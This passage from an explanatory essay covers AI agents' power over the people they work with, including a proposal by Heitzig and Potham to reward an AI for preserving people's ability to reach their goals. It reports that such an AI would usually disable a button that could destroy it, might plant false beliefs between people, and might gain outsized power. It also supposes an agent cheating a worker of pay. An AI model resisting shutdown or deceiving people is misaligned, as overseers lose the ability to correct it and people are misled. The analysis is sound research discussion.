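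A long-running company agent could have every feature in the table. The owners can switch it off, which protects them better than it protects the technician. If the agent raises profits by not paying her, they may not look closely at why profits rose. She needs a written promise, money held outside the agent's control, and someone to complain to who doesn't share in those profits. The most likely harms are a broken promise or unfair blame, since neither requires great power.

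A system that owned its servers, earned its own money and had robots to repair it could replace the people who helped it and would have little to fear from them. Only its care for people or its rules would then protect them, and no developer could retrain it if those proved weak. If there were many such systems, selection could also favour the ones that gave people the least. No such system exists, but one would make the worst forms of discarding possible.

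### Rewarding an AI for keeping people powerful

An AI might need a kind of care that doesn't depend on guessing correctly what each person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose rewarding an AI for keeping people able to pursue many different goals, whatever their actual goals are. They measure a person's power in bits as

log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

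where each C is her chance of achieving one possible goal, reduced if she has to wait for it. Someone who can certainly achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits. Four goals with a 50% chance each give her 0 bits, the same as one certain goal, because the formula favours reliable options.

The proposal then combines everyone's power so that the AI can't easily sacrifice one person for another. In its simplest version, the combined score is

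−log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

where I₁, I₂ and so on are each person's bits. If the technician and the investor each have 1 bit, the score is 0. If the technician loses hers, the score stays below 0 however powerful the investor becomes. A stronger setting can protect her against gains to several other people. Her usefulness to the AI doesn't appear in the formula, so the AI would have the same reason to protect her power after the robots arrived.

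Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in some simple cases. It would make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will act. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time and didn't mind waiting much, it would ask them once to confirm an order. It would usually let people pause it, unless they did so too often or relied heavily on its help. But it would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because it would expect its destruction to leave people permanently weaker.

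The proposal would also leave an AI with some of the features that cause concern, because the AI would pursue a long-term outcome and need a detailed model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham accept that it might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate, and that it might gain more power than the people it was helping. They want it to favour better-scoring actions without always taking the best-scoring one, which would limit the damage from errors in its measure of power.

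The technician also might not get her bonus. An AI with this objective generally prefers to divide resources equally, so it might give the money to someone poorer unless it had bound itself to pay her. Nobody has yet tested the approach in a large system with real people. If the AI's model of human power was wrong, people might want to destroy it, but it would probably have disabled the button.
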